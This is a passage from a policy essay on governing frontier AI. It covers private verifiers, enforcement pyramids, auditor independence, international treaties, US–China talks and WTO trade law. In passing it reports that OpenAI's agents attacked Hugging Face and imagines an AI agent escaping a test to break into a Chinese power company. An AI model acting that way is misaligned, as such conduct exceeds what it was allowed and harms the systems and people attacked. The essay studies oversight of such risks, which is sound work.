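If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

Supporters like this approach because verifiers can change their tests without waiting for Congress. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far and praises it for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". The flexibility also means that two verifiers could hold similar developers to different standards. The bill limits the difference by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every assessment.

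### Private regulators in competition

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose giving private bodies a larger role. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice, which would write detailed rules for its clients and monitor them. The government would check each regulator's results and withdraw its licence if they were poor.

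Competition gives private regulators a reason to invent better methods. If one firm found a way to test a model's hacking ability in two days instead of two weeks, developers would switch to that firm, and its rivals would have to improve. The firms could also pay salaries that government agencies cannot match. The FRONTIER Act appeals to Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, in large part for these reasons. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

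But a private regulator can also win clients by being lenient. Credit rating agencies competed for the business of the banks whose securities they rated, and gave high ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by judging each regulator's results, which is difficult when the result that matters is a rare disaster.

If a careless private regulator had five clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, it would still have a 60 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years. A careful regulator with five clients, each with a 0.2 per cent chance, would have a clean record 90 per cent of the time. Even after a decade, the government might not be able to tell the two apart. It would do better to look at smaller failures, or to give every private regulator the same model with a hidden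 flaw and see which ones found it.

The FRONTIER Act would hold verifiers accountable mainly through their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and recommended good enough fixes. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, so a merely careless verifier could lose its licence but would not owe damages. Without this immunity, a small testing firm might refuse the work, because it could not survive a single lawsuit over a billion-dollar accident.

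### The enforcement pyramid

Private bodies can find a breach, but the government still has to decide how to respond. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of responses, with advice, which deals with most cases, at the base and the harshest penalties at the top. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the company resists, and moves back down if it cooperates.

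A developer's framework might promise that outside experts will attack each new model's safeguards before release. An auditor might then find that the developer released a model without this testing.

1. **Advice.** An official asks what happened. The company blames a busy schedule and agrees to run the test within a week.
2. **Warning.** A week later it has not started. The regulator sends a formal letter that sets a ten-day deadline and states the penalty for missing it.
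3. **Fine.** The company misses the deadline, and the regulator charges it $1 million a day. That is too little to hurt a large developer, so it pays and carries on.
4. **Suspension.** The regulator orders the company to take the model offline until the test is finished.
5. **Ban.** The company secretly restores access for its best customers. The regulator bars it from offering frontier models at all.

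Ayres and Braithwaite argued that gentle methods work because the regulator can resort to severe penalties. A company has good reason to take a regulator's phone call seriously if it knows the regulator can shut down its product. Starting with advice also saves money and avoids antagonising companies that made an honest mistake.

A regulator also needs the middle steps. Britain's AI Security Institute can only offer advice, while the export controls that the US Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026 had the effect of a suspension. The EU's AI Office can use most steps of the pyramid. The FRONTIER Act would add suspensions that lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary issues a final order, and prison sentences of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully breaks them.

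The pyramid suits breaches that a company can repair. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, a friendly reminder followed by a ten-day deadline could come too late. For irreversible steps like this, the regulator should start near the top of the pyramid.

### When the client pays the auditor

All these systems depend on somebody telling the regulator the truth, and an auditor that reports bad news may lose its client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required these plants to have private auditors measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

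The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a different system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Technicians measured a random sample of the plants again to check the auditors' readings.
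- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles in smoke). The technicians' own measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

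This is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who hires and pays it. It does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A government that copied only the fixed fee might get much less than the full improvement.

The American AI laws and bills deal with only part of the problem. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act ban payments that depend on an audit's result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The FRONTIER Act lets very large developers choose among licensed verifiers, and the White House Accord leaves its signatories to hire their own auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, but would not have to. Gujarat had a similar check in its repeat measurements, but auditors there knew that technicians would check some of their readings.

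An auditor can also depend on a developer for more than its fee. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't prove that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but a public fund for computing costs would remove the doubt.

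Pollution is much easier to measure than AI safety. A technician can count the particles from the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. But if two teams test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they may disagree because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. A regulator could not tell from the disagreement alone which team had been careless, and it could not pay a bonus for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

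A California Chamber of Commerce representative made a similar point against AB 1405, telling legislators that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. A supporter replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. That comparison also supports the Chamber's argument, because financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply.

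The objection is much weaker for factual questions. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it switched the safeguards off as planned, and who had access to the model's weights. A second auditor can check the same records. Gujarat's reforms should therefore transfer well to the yearly audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, which check whether a company met its obligations. They would help less with the harder judgement of whether its safeguards are good enough. For that judgement, a regulator could have two verifiers assess the same model separately and investigate when they disagree.

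Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. If only three firms could assess a frontier model and two of them already advised its developer, the regulator would have no real choice. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many verifiers exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are. Until the market grows, governments may need to employ some of the testers themselves.

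## The case for international organisations and treaties

Supporters of international organisations and treaties argue that governments have to work together to manage risks that cross borders. A dangerous model developed in Beijing or Paris could harm Californians, for example if criminals used it to shut down a hospital's network or start an epidemic. California can approve auditors, but it cannot send them into a developer's offices in either city. Supporters also argue that some governments will limit their own developers only if their rivals do the same.

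### Why governments might accept limits together

Suppose a safety rule would halve a 1 per cent chance of an AI accident that would cost the world $1 trillion. The rule would save the world $5 billion on average. If the developer's own country would suffer a fifth of the damage, the rule is worth $1 billion to that country, so its government would reject the rule if complying cost $2 billion. But suppose five countries each have a developer like this one and would share the damage from any accident equally. If all five adopt the rule, each pays $2 billion and avoids an average of $5 billion of damage, because the rule also makes it safer from the other four countries' developers. Each government would gain from a joint agreement, provided it could trust the others to comply.

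A government that expects military or economic advantages from AI may also be reluctant to slow its own developers while those in rival countries keep working. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that governments will probably need one another's help to check compliance, because the supply chain for AI chips runs through many countries.

Companies might also welcome some common rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers do not want to send a dozen governments slightly different versions of the same information, or repeat tests that produce the same evidence.

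This argument depends on governments roughly agreeing about the danger. A government that estimated the chance of the accident at 1 in 100,000 would value the five-country agreement at $5 million, so it would not pay $2 billion for it.

### What an international body could do

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorts them by function. The table lists six functions that matter for severe risks.

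| Function | Example from another field | What exists for AI | What people have proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | UN scientific panel, International AI Safety Report | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Shared standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Joint AI committee of two standards bodies, ISO and IEC | International AI Organisation that certifies countries |
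| Incident warning | 1986 convention on early notice of nuclear accidents | US–China channel, agreed in September 2026 | Global AI Observatory with a shared incident database |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None outside the EU | International AI Agency |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Joint tests by some national institutes | Joint AI Safety Laboratory |
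| Sharing of benefits | IAEA help with civilian nuclear technology | Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects | International AI Agency |

Governments give up little by taking part in scientific assessment, since they only have to lend some experts. They would give up much more by accepting inspection, because foreign officials would enter data centres that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. This difference probably explains why governments have begun with science and discussion.

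Even scientific assessment is harder for AI than for the climate. Maas and Villalobos cite one critic who notes that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the climate panel. Other critics point out that climate scientists have plenty of data, while researchers studying digital technology often cannot access the data they need. If developers keep their test results private, an international panel may be unable to say much about the newest models.

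### The bodies that already exist

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They write a yearly summary of the evidence, but do not recommend policies or cover military AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue is a meeting for all UN members, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can impose duties on a government or a company.

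The International AI Safety Report covers the risks of general-purpose AI in more detail. Britain commissioned it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and experts from 33 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Signing shows that a state intends to join, but only ratification binds it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In its first year more than a dozen states signed but none ratified.

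Even once in force, the convention would do little about severe risks. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it excludes national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems that are not yet available to users is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, so the convention would not cover many of the dangers of a model that a developer uses only internally. Governments must address risks from private companies, but they can do so through measures other than the treaty's own duties.

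The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a reporting system for developers, based on a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models and reporting their limits. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, answered the OECD's first questionnaire in 2025. The OECD does not audit the answers, but it publishes them so readers can compare what companies claim to do.

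The AI summits have attracted more political attention. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The declarations are not binding. Each host also chooses its own priorities and provides the staff, so governments can drop a subject when the summit moves. In Seoul, governments said they hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds. Belfield suggests a permanent secretariat, which could continue unfinished work between summits and check whether companies had kept their promises.

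National testing institutes have formed a more technical network. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have no power over developers or one another, but the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. If institutes agree on the best way to test for a particular danger and their governments write that method into law, it will in effect become an international standard.

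### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the leading developers, have agreed to talk about AI but have put very little in writing. President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and a White House fact sheet of the 25th announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's statement the next day described the same two arrangements but called them a dialogue and a channel on AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also used "AI" throughout.

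The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to use President Trump's term, "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a more cautious reply from the Chinese foreign ministry, that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference in names matters mainly if the two governments also mean different things by them. For example, an "AI incident" might include a faulty hospital program, while an official could read "super intelligence" as covering only the most advanced models.

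Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Even so, an informal channel could be valuable. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. A quick warning from Washington could reduce the risk of retaliation if Beijing believed it.

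After the September announcements, China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This fits the White House's reference to the "next" exchange, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as the first. Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

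In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings but warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times quotes him describing the agreement in two ways (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that chose one target by itself would break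 the first version but perhaps not the second.

According to Xinhua's more general account of the meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement, so neither side can point to an agreed wording if they later disagree. Presidents Biden and Xi were more precise in November 2024, when both governments published an agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

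### Why states choose soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offer an explanation for such loose agreements in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They compare agreements on three features:

- **Obligation:** whether the agreement legally binds the states.
- **Precision:** how exactly it states what they must do.
- **Delegation:** whether a court or another outside body can interpret and apply it.

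An agreement is hard law if it is legally binding, precise and enforced by an international body, and softer if it is weak on any of these. The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind the states that ratified it, but it is softer than its legal status suggests because many of its duties are general and no international court or inspectorate would enforce them. The US–China incident channel is weak on all three criteria.

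Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law helps most when states could gain a lot by cheating and cheating is hard to detect. A state that breaks a precise, binding promise damages its reputation more than one that ignores a vague declaration. Hard law can also let an outside body settle disputes about cases the negotiators did not foresee. Both advantages would be useful in an agreement on AI, because a government could gain a lot from secretly training a more powerful model.

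Binding international agreements are difficult to negotiate because each government examines every word. They also take decisions away from national leaders, who resist this most strongly on security matters. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, while a president can agree to a communication channel without a vote. Maas and Villalobos note that American policy has been shifting from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

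Uncertainty is another reason to prefer soft law. A government that does not know whether a limit will help it or its rival in five years may refuse to sign a permanent treaty but agree to try an informal rule. But it can also quietly abandon that rule, as the governments that met in Seoul did with their plan for risk thresholds.

Binding treaties also often achieve less than intended. Scholefield and colleagues cite a review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties were more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms.

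States can start with weak obligations and strengthen them later. In a framework convention, they first agree on general aims and institutions, then negotiate detailed protocols. The UN climate convention works this way. Villalobos and Maas recommend this method for AI, but they want states to list the likely protocols and set timetables at the start, because governments might otherwise complete the easy first stage and never negotiate the protocols.

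### An atomic energy agency for AI

Several world leaders suggested in 2023 that AI needed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA sets standards to stop countries from diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, sends inspectors to check them, and helps countries to use nuclear technology peacefully. Belfield explains in detail how an International AI Agency could do the same three jobs:

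- **Setting standards:** It would agree with governments on risk thresholds, tests, security against theft and the evidence that a developer must provide.
- **Monitoring:** It would check that companies and governments followed these standards, at first from a distance and later perhaps by visiting data centres.
- **Sharing benefits:** It would help countries gain skills, computing power and access to frontier models for public projects.

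The agency would therefore have a dual mandate to promote frontier AI and to make it safe. This would give countries without frontier developers something in return for accepting rules, and so a reason to join. It could also create a conflict of interest if officials who wanted to promote a model's benefits became less willing to find fault with it.

Belfield expects governments to build the agency in stages. National institutes would first test new models and share the results. Their network would agree on methods, and the AI summits would turn those methods into common standards. The agency could then compare companies' published claims with the findings of independent testers. In the last stage, auditors would inspect data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. The IAEA, which now has 178 member countries, also grew slowly. Its first safeguards,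 in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

Critics have raised three main objections to the comparison. The first is that governments agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield replies that the institutes' tests will provide the missing evidence. The tests could do this for hacking, which testers can observe directly. For loss of control, experts might still disagree, given the same results, about what a more capable model would do.

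Belfield argues that the agency could inspect training because it needs large and expensive data centres. He calculates that by 2030 the largest training run could use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, so inspectors would have little trouble finding the site. He agrees with critics that a finished model is intangible, unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh. He also admits that the case for the agency would be much weaker if developers learned to train powerful models with less computation or across many small sites. Inspections would do nothing about weights already published or stolen.

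Belfield rejects the objection that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments call it remarkably successful at agreeing on safeguards and detecting violations. But detecting a violation does not guarantee that the state will stop. The IAEA found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1993, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agency would have the same problem unless its members agreed in advance what to do about a violator. Belfield wants access to advanced chips to depend on compliance.

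Robert Trager and others have proposed a less intrusive body, an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. It would check whether a government had adequate rules and enforced them, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization examines how countries supervise airlines. Countries would have to reveal fewer commercial secrets. But a government that wanted to protect its leading developer could pass good laws but enforce them weakly, so certifiers would still need some evidence from inside the companies.

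### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that governments could sign without first creating a large agency. It is conditional because developers could keep training powerful models as long as public testers judged the risk acceptable. It would work as follows:

1. **Trigger.** A developer plans to use more training computation than a set threshold. National testing institutes choose the threshold, revise it and can add other measures of risk.
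2. **Model audits.** Public testers examine the model at intervals during its development, with some access to its inner workings. They can also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are low enough.
3. **Company audits.** Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture, meaning whether its staff really treat safety as a priority.
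4. **Pause.** If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government responsible for the developer must make sure that it pauses the model's development.
5. **Monitoring.** Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation they use, while governments track chips and look for unreported data centres.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. The United States and China would both have to join for it to be effective. Some other proposals would let a joint international laboratory train models that nobody else could, but this treaty would not exempt such a laboratory.

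The proposed treaty leaves the training compute threshold open, although it would determine how many developers were covered. Other international proposals suggest thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, compared with 10^25 in the EU's safety rules and 10^26 in California's. By Belfield's estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 operations to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page, and 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4. The lowest threshold would make a treaty on catastrophic risk apply to thousands of harmless projects. A higher one would be easier to administer but might miss efficiently trained models.

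The decision to pause would depend on tests that are still immature. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a low score on a test of dangerous skills is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help someone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them correctly may still be little help to an amateur in a laboratory. Righetti wants tests that would convince politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts with laboratory work.

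The proposed wording also doesn't make clear what happens if tests are inconclusive. Testers should "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the treaty requires a pause only if testers determine that the model does pose such a risk. One government could therefore read an inconclusive result as requiring a pause, while another could let its developer continue. Negotiators would have to settle this first, because inconclusive results are likely.

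The United States and China would also have to decide whose testers to believe. Each would almost certainly refuse to let the other's officials examine the inner workings of its models. Under mutual recognition, each country's institute would test its own developers' models, and each government would have to trust the other's assurance that a new model was safe enough to keep training. Joint work on less sensitive models could build some of that trust, but the two countries have only begun to discuss testing methods.

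Scholefield and colleagues accept that politicians and the public may need to see the danger differently before a treaty is possible, and that people often react only after concrete harm. They therefore recommend starting with incident reports, security audits and checks on cloud customers, which individual countries can introduce now and which would be useful even if nobody signed the treaty.

### Governments that reject global regulation

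The strongest opposition comes from the United States, whose developers would carry much of the burden. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. Trump has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He has also acknowledged some risk, telling leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people needed to watch.

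Bessent defends this position on security grounds, saying that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which attackers are already using. A treaty that paused American training could deprive the country of that defence. The argument is reasonable for attacks from outside, since better models can find and repair software flaws first. It does not apply to accidents caused by American models, and a lead of only a few months would leave little time to prepare for whatever a rival built next.

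Opponents can also object that voters would have even less control over an international agency than over an independent national regulator. A mistake in a global rule would affect every country at once, whereas governments with different rules can learn from one another's failures. These are good reasons to limit an agency's powers and make it explain its decisions. They are much weaker reasons to oppose an incident channel or a common testing method, because a government can ignore either one if it proves harmful.

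China's foreign ministry publicly supports a central role for the United Nations in governing AI, and in 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Before the September summit, however, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China may sincerely hold both positions, because a government can support a UN forum where it has many allies and still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres.

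American policy could change before China's. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her opponents would ask why the United States should stop while China continues, and her most persuasive answer would be an agreement with China.

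## The case for trade agreements and export controls

None of the new international bodies for AI can compel a government to act, but trade law can at least impose economic penalties on one that refuses. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreements already bind its 166 members, including the United States, China and every EU country. A member that accuses another of breaking the rules can take the dispute to a panel. If it wins and the other government does not comply, the WTO can let it retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. Governments also control access to two things AI developers want, foreign customers and advanced chips.

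Supporters hope that trade agreements can remove needless differences between national safety rules, so that a developer can test a model once for several markets. Some would go further and withhold chips or market access from countries that do not regulate their own developers.

### Is a model a product or a service?

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) limits governments' use of product rules to obstruct imports. It covers binding rules on a product's characteristics or production, and the tests that check compliance, but not services.

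A car with an AI model inside is clearly a product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and charges for the answers seems to sell a service, since the customer never receives the model. Downloadable weights are harder to classify. WTO members have discussed electronic commerce since 1998, but IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that 25 years of talks had not settled which digital exports count as goods. The EU notified other WTO members of its draft AI Act under the TBT Agreement in 2021, so its officials apparently thought at least part of the Act regulated products.

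If a model counts as a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead. A country's main duties under GATS depend on promises it made sector by sector, often in the 1990s. These promises can cover more than expected. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an American promise on "other recreational services" covered online gambling from Antigua, although the United States said it had never meant to include gambling. An old promise on computer services might cover access to a frontier model. A government could still defend a safety rule under the treaty's exceptions for public order, human life and national security.

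*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI could conflict with both treaties. Sekine (2024), in *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, concludes that WTO rules are poorly suited to AI. A government drafting a safety rule would therefore be wise to ensure it meets the TBT Agreement's tests, even if a panel might later decide that the agreement does not apply.

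### How a testing rule would fare

Suppose Japan banned the sale of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until an approved laboratory had tested whether it could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The United States might complain that the rule delayed its developers.

A panel would check whether Japan treated foreign models no worse than its own. A threshold that covered only American models would not automatically fail this test. The Appellate Body has accepted unequal effects if they result entirely from a legitimate distinction, such as one between more and less dangerous products. But a panel would be suspicious if Japan had set the threshold just above its own largest model.

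Japan would have little trouble showing a legitimate aim, because the agreement lists national security and human health and safety as examples. The harder question is whether the rule restricts trade more than necessary. Panels usually compare the rule with alternatives that would restrict trade less and achieve as much. Several countries challenged Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes, arguing that measures such as higher taxes would work as well. They lost in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020.

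The United States could propose that developers test their own models and publish the results. Japan could reasonably reply that a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to test it leniently. A challenge to the length of the review might be stronger. If 30 days of testing found as many dangers as 90, Japan would struggle to justify the other 60. Both sides would have limited evidence, since nobody knows precisely how many dangerous models either review would catch. The agreement lets a panel consider how bad the consequences would be if the rule's aim were not met, which helps a government that wants to prevent rare disasters.

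Japan would also have to base its rule on any relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. If the rule followed the standard, a panel would presume that it was not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the United States proved otherwise. The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI but contains no test of hacking or biological knowledge, so Japan could reasonably write its own test.

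This clause will become more important once an international body agrees on tests for dangerous capabilities. A good standard would protect governments that adopted it from trade complaints. But if the standard is weak, governments could be discouraged from requiring more, because they might have to defend any stricter rule before a panel.

The agreement also regulates the tests themselves. The laboratory could be no stricter than necessary to give Japan adequate confidence that a model complied with its rules, and it would have to protect trade secrets and put foreign models in the same queue as Japanese ones. If a developer changed its model after approval, the laboratory could check only whether the model still complied. That limit suits a toaster with a new plug, but a little extra training can change much of what a model does, so the laboratory might have to repeat most of its tests.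 The underlying problem, which Ko (2026) identifies in a Korean article on the EU AI Act and the TBT Agreement, is that the agreement was written for physical goods that stay the same after they are sold.

Japan would normally have to publish a draft, notify other members and consider their comments. In an emergency, it could skip these steps if it notified the other members immediately afterwards. So the agreement would not stop a government from acting within hours of a serious AI attack.

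The agreement makes a country responsible for its states' and provinces' compliance with these duties, so a badly designed law in California could lead to a case against the United States.

A carefully drafted testing rule would probably survive this process, which might improve it by making officials justify each restriction. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) calls on the European Commission to use TBT rules to stop differing AI laws from becoming unjustified trade barriers, and also calls for a WTO working group on AI.

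However, the WTO is much weaker than its treaties suggest. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case can appeal to the empty body and leave the dispute unresolved, unless it has joined a separate arrangement for appeals. Third World Network, an advocacy group, describes the WTO's 2026 ministerial conference in Cameroon as a failure. The United States also insists that each country judges its own security interests, and it could use that argument to defend almost any restriction on frontier AI.

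### Source code and audits

Some regional trade agreements limit what safety inspectors can see, because they bar governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of its sale. The United States promoted these clauses in the 2010s. According to *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, the US government wanted to stop what large American technology companies regarded as the "forced transfer" of their software.

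Two such clauses are Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) and Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Australia, Canada and Britain. Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces the opening paragraphs of Article 14.17.

| | USMCA, Article 19.16 | CPTPP, Article 14.17 |
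|---|---|---|
| What a government cannot demand as a condition of sale | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it | Source code |
| Software covered | Any software owned by a person from another member country | Mass-market software, except software for critical infrastructure |
| Access for regulators | Allowed for specific inquiries and proceedings, with safeguards against disclosure | No similar exception in the article, although the agreement has general exceptions for safety and security |

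Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) argues that the American clause obstructs audits. The consumer group says the exception covers only a specific investigation or proceeding, so a regulator might have to wait for harm before it could look at the code, and might be unable to justify an investigation without seeing the code first. The group adds that the clause limits independent outside audits.

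This complaint is only partly right, because the treaty lets a regulator obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". An inspection or examination can take place before anything goes wrong, but it has to be "specific", and it is unclear from the article whether a law could order one for every new frontier model. The complaint about independent auditors is stronger, because the exception mentions regulatory bodies and courts, not private firms. Canada would probably breach the clause if it made OpenAI give its code to a private auditor before selling a model. A Canadian regulator could more safely request the code itself and hire the auditor to help.

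Most current safety tests need no source code. For example, a tester can give a model hacking tasks to see whether it will help with a cyber-attack. The source-code clauses would matter more if auditors wanted to inspect the training software for a hidden flaw, or check that a developer's own tests did what the developer claimed. It is unclear whether the clauses also protect a model's weights, since programmers do not write weights. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and weights as a possible result of the agreement's current review, but no government has published a full proposal.

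The clauses protect only foreign companies, so the United States can demand source code from American developers whenever Congress allows it. Canada and Mexico are in a weaker position, because the frontier models their citizens use are mostly American. In October 2023 the American government withdrew its support for a similar clause in WTO talks, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies.

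Negotiators could fix most of these problems by adding a sentence that allows safety examinations before release, including by auditors whom a regulator appoints. The CPTPP's members could add one while they review the agreement's chapter on electronic commerce. PECC's *Report of the Track 1.5 Process to Review and Update the CPTPP* (2025) gives them recommendations from experts in several Pacific countries, including China. The European Parliament wants future digital trade agreements to go further and give independent researchers access to source code. Developers would resist that much more strongly.

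### Digital economy agreements

Newer agreements mention AI directly. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. In Article 8.2, members agree to "endeavour" to promote frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. They should also try to consider international principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability (people's ability to understand how a system reached its result).

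The word "endeavour" makes these promises hard to enforce. A government could hold one conference on AI safety and claim to have met its obligation. The article also sets no compute threshold, test or deadline for incident reports. It can still help officials compare their national rules, but it adds little to the declarations from the AI summits. Sekine notes that the EU, despite having the most detailed law, had not promoted AI governance in its own trade agreements by 2024. The European Parliament now wants every future digital trade agreement to include cooperation between regulators on AI.

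### Recognising another country's tests

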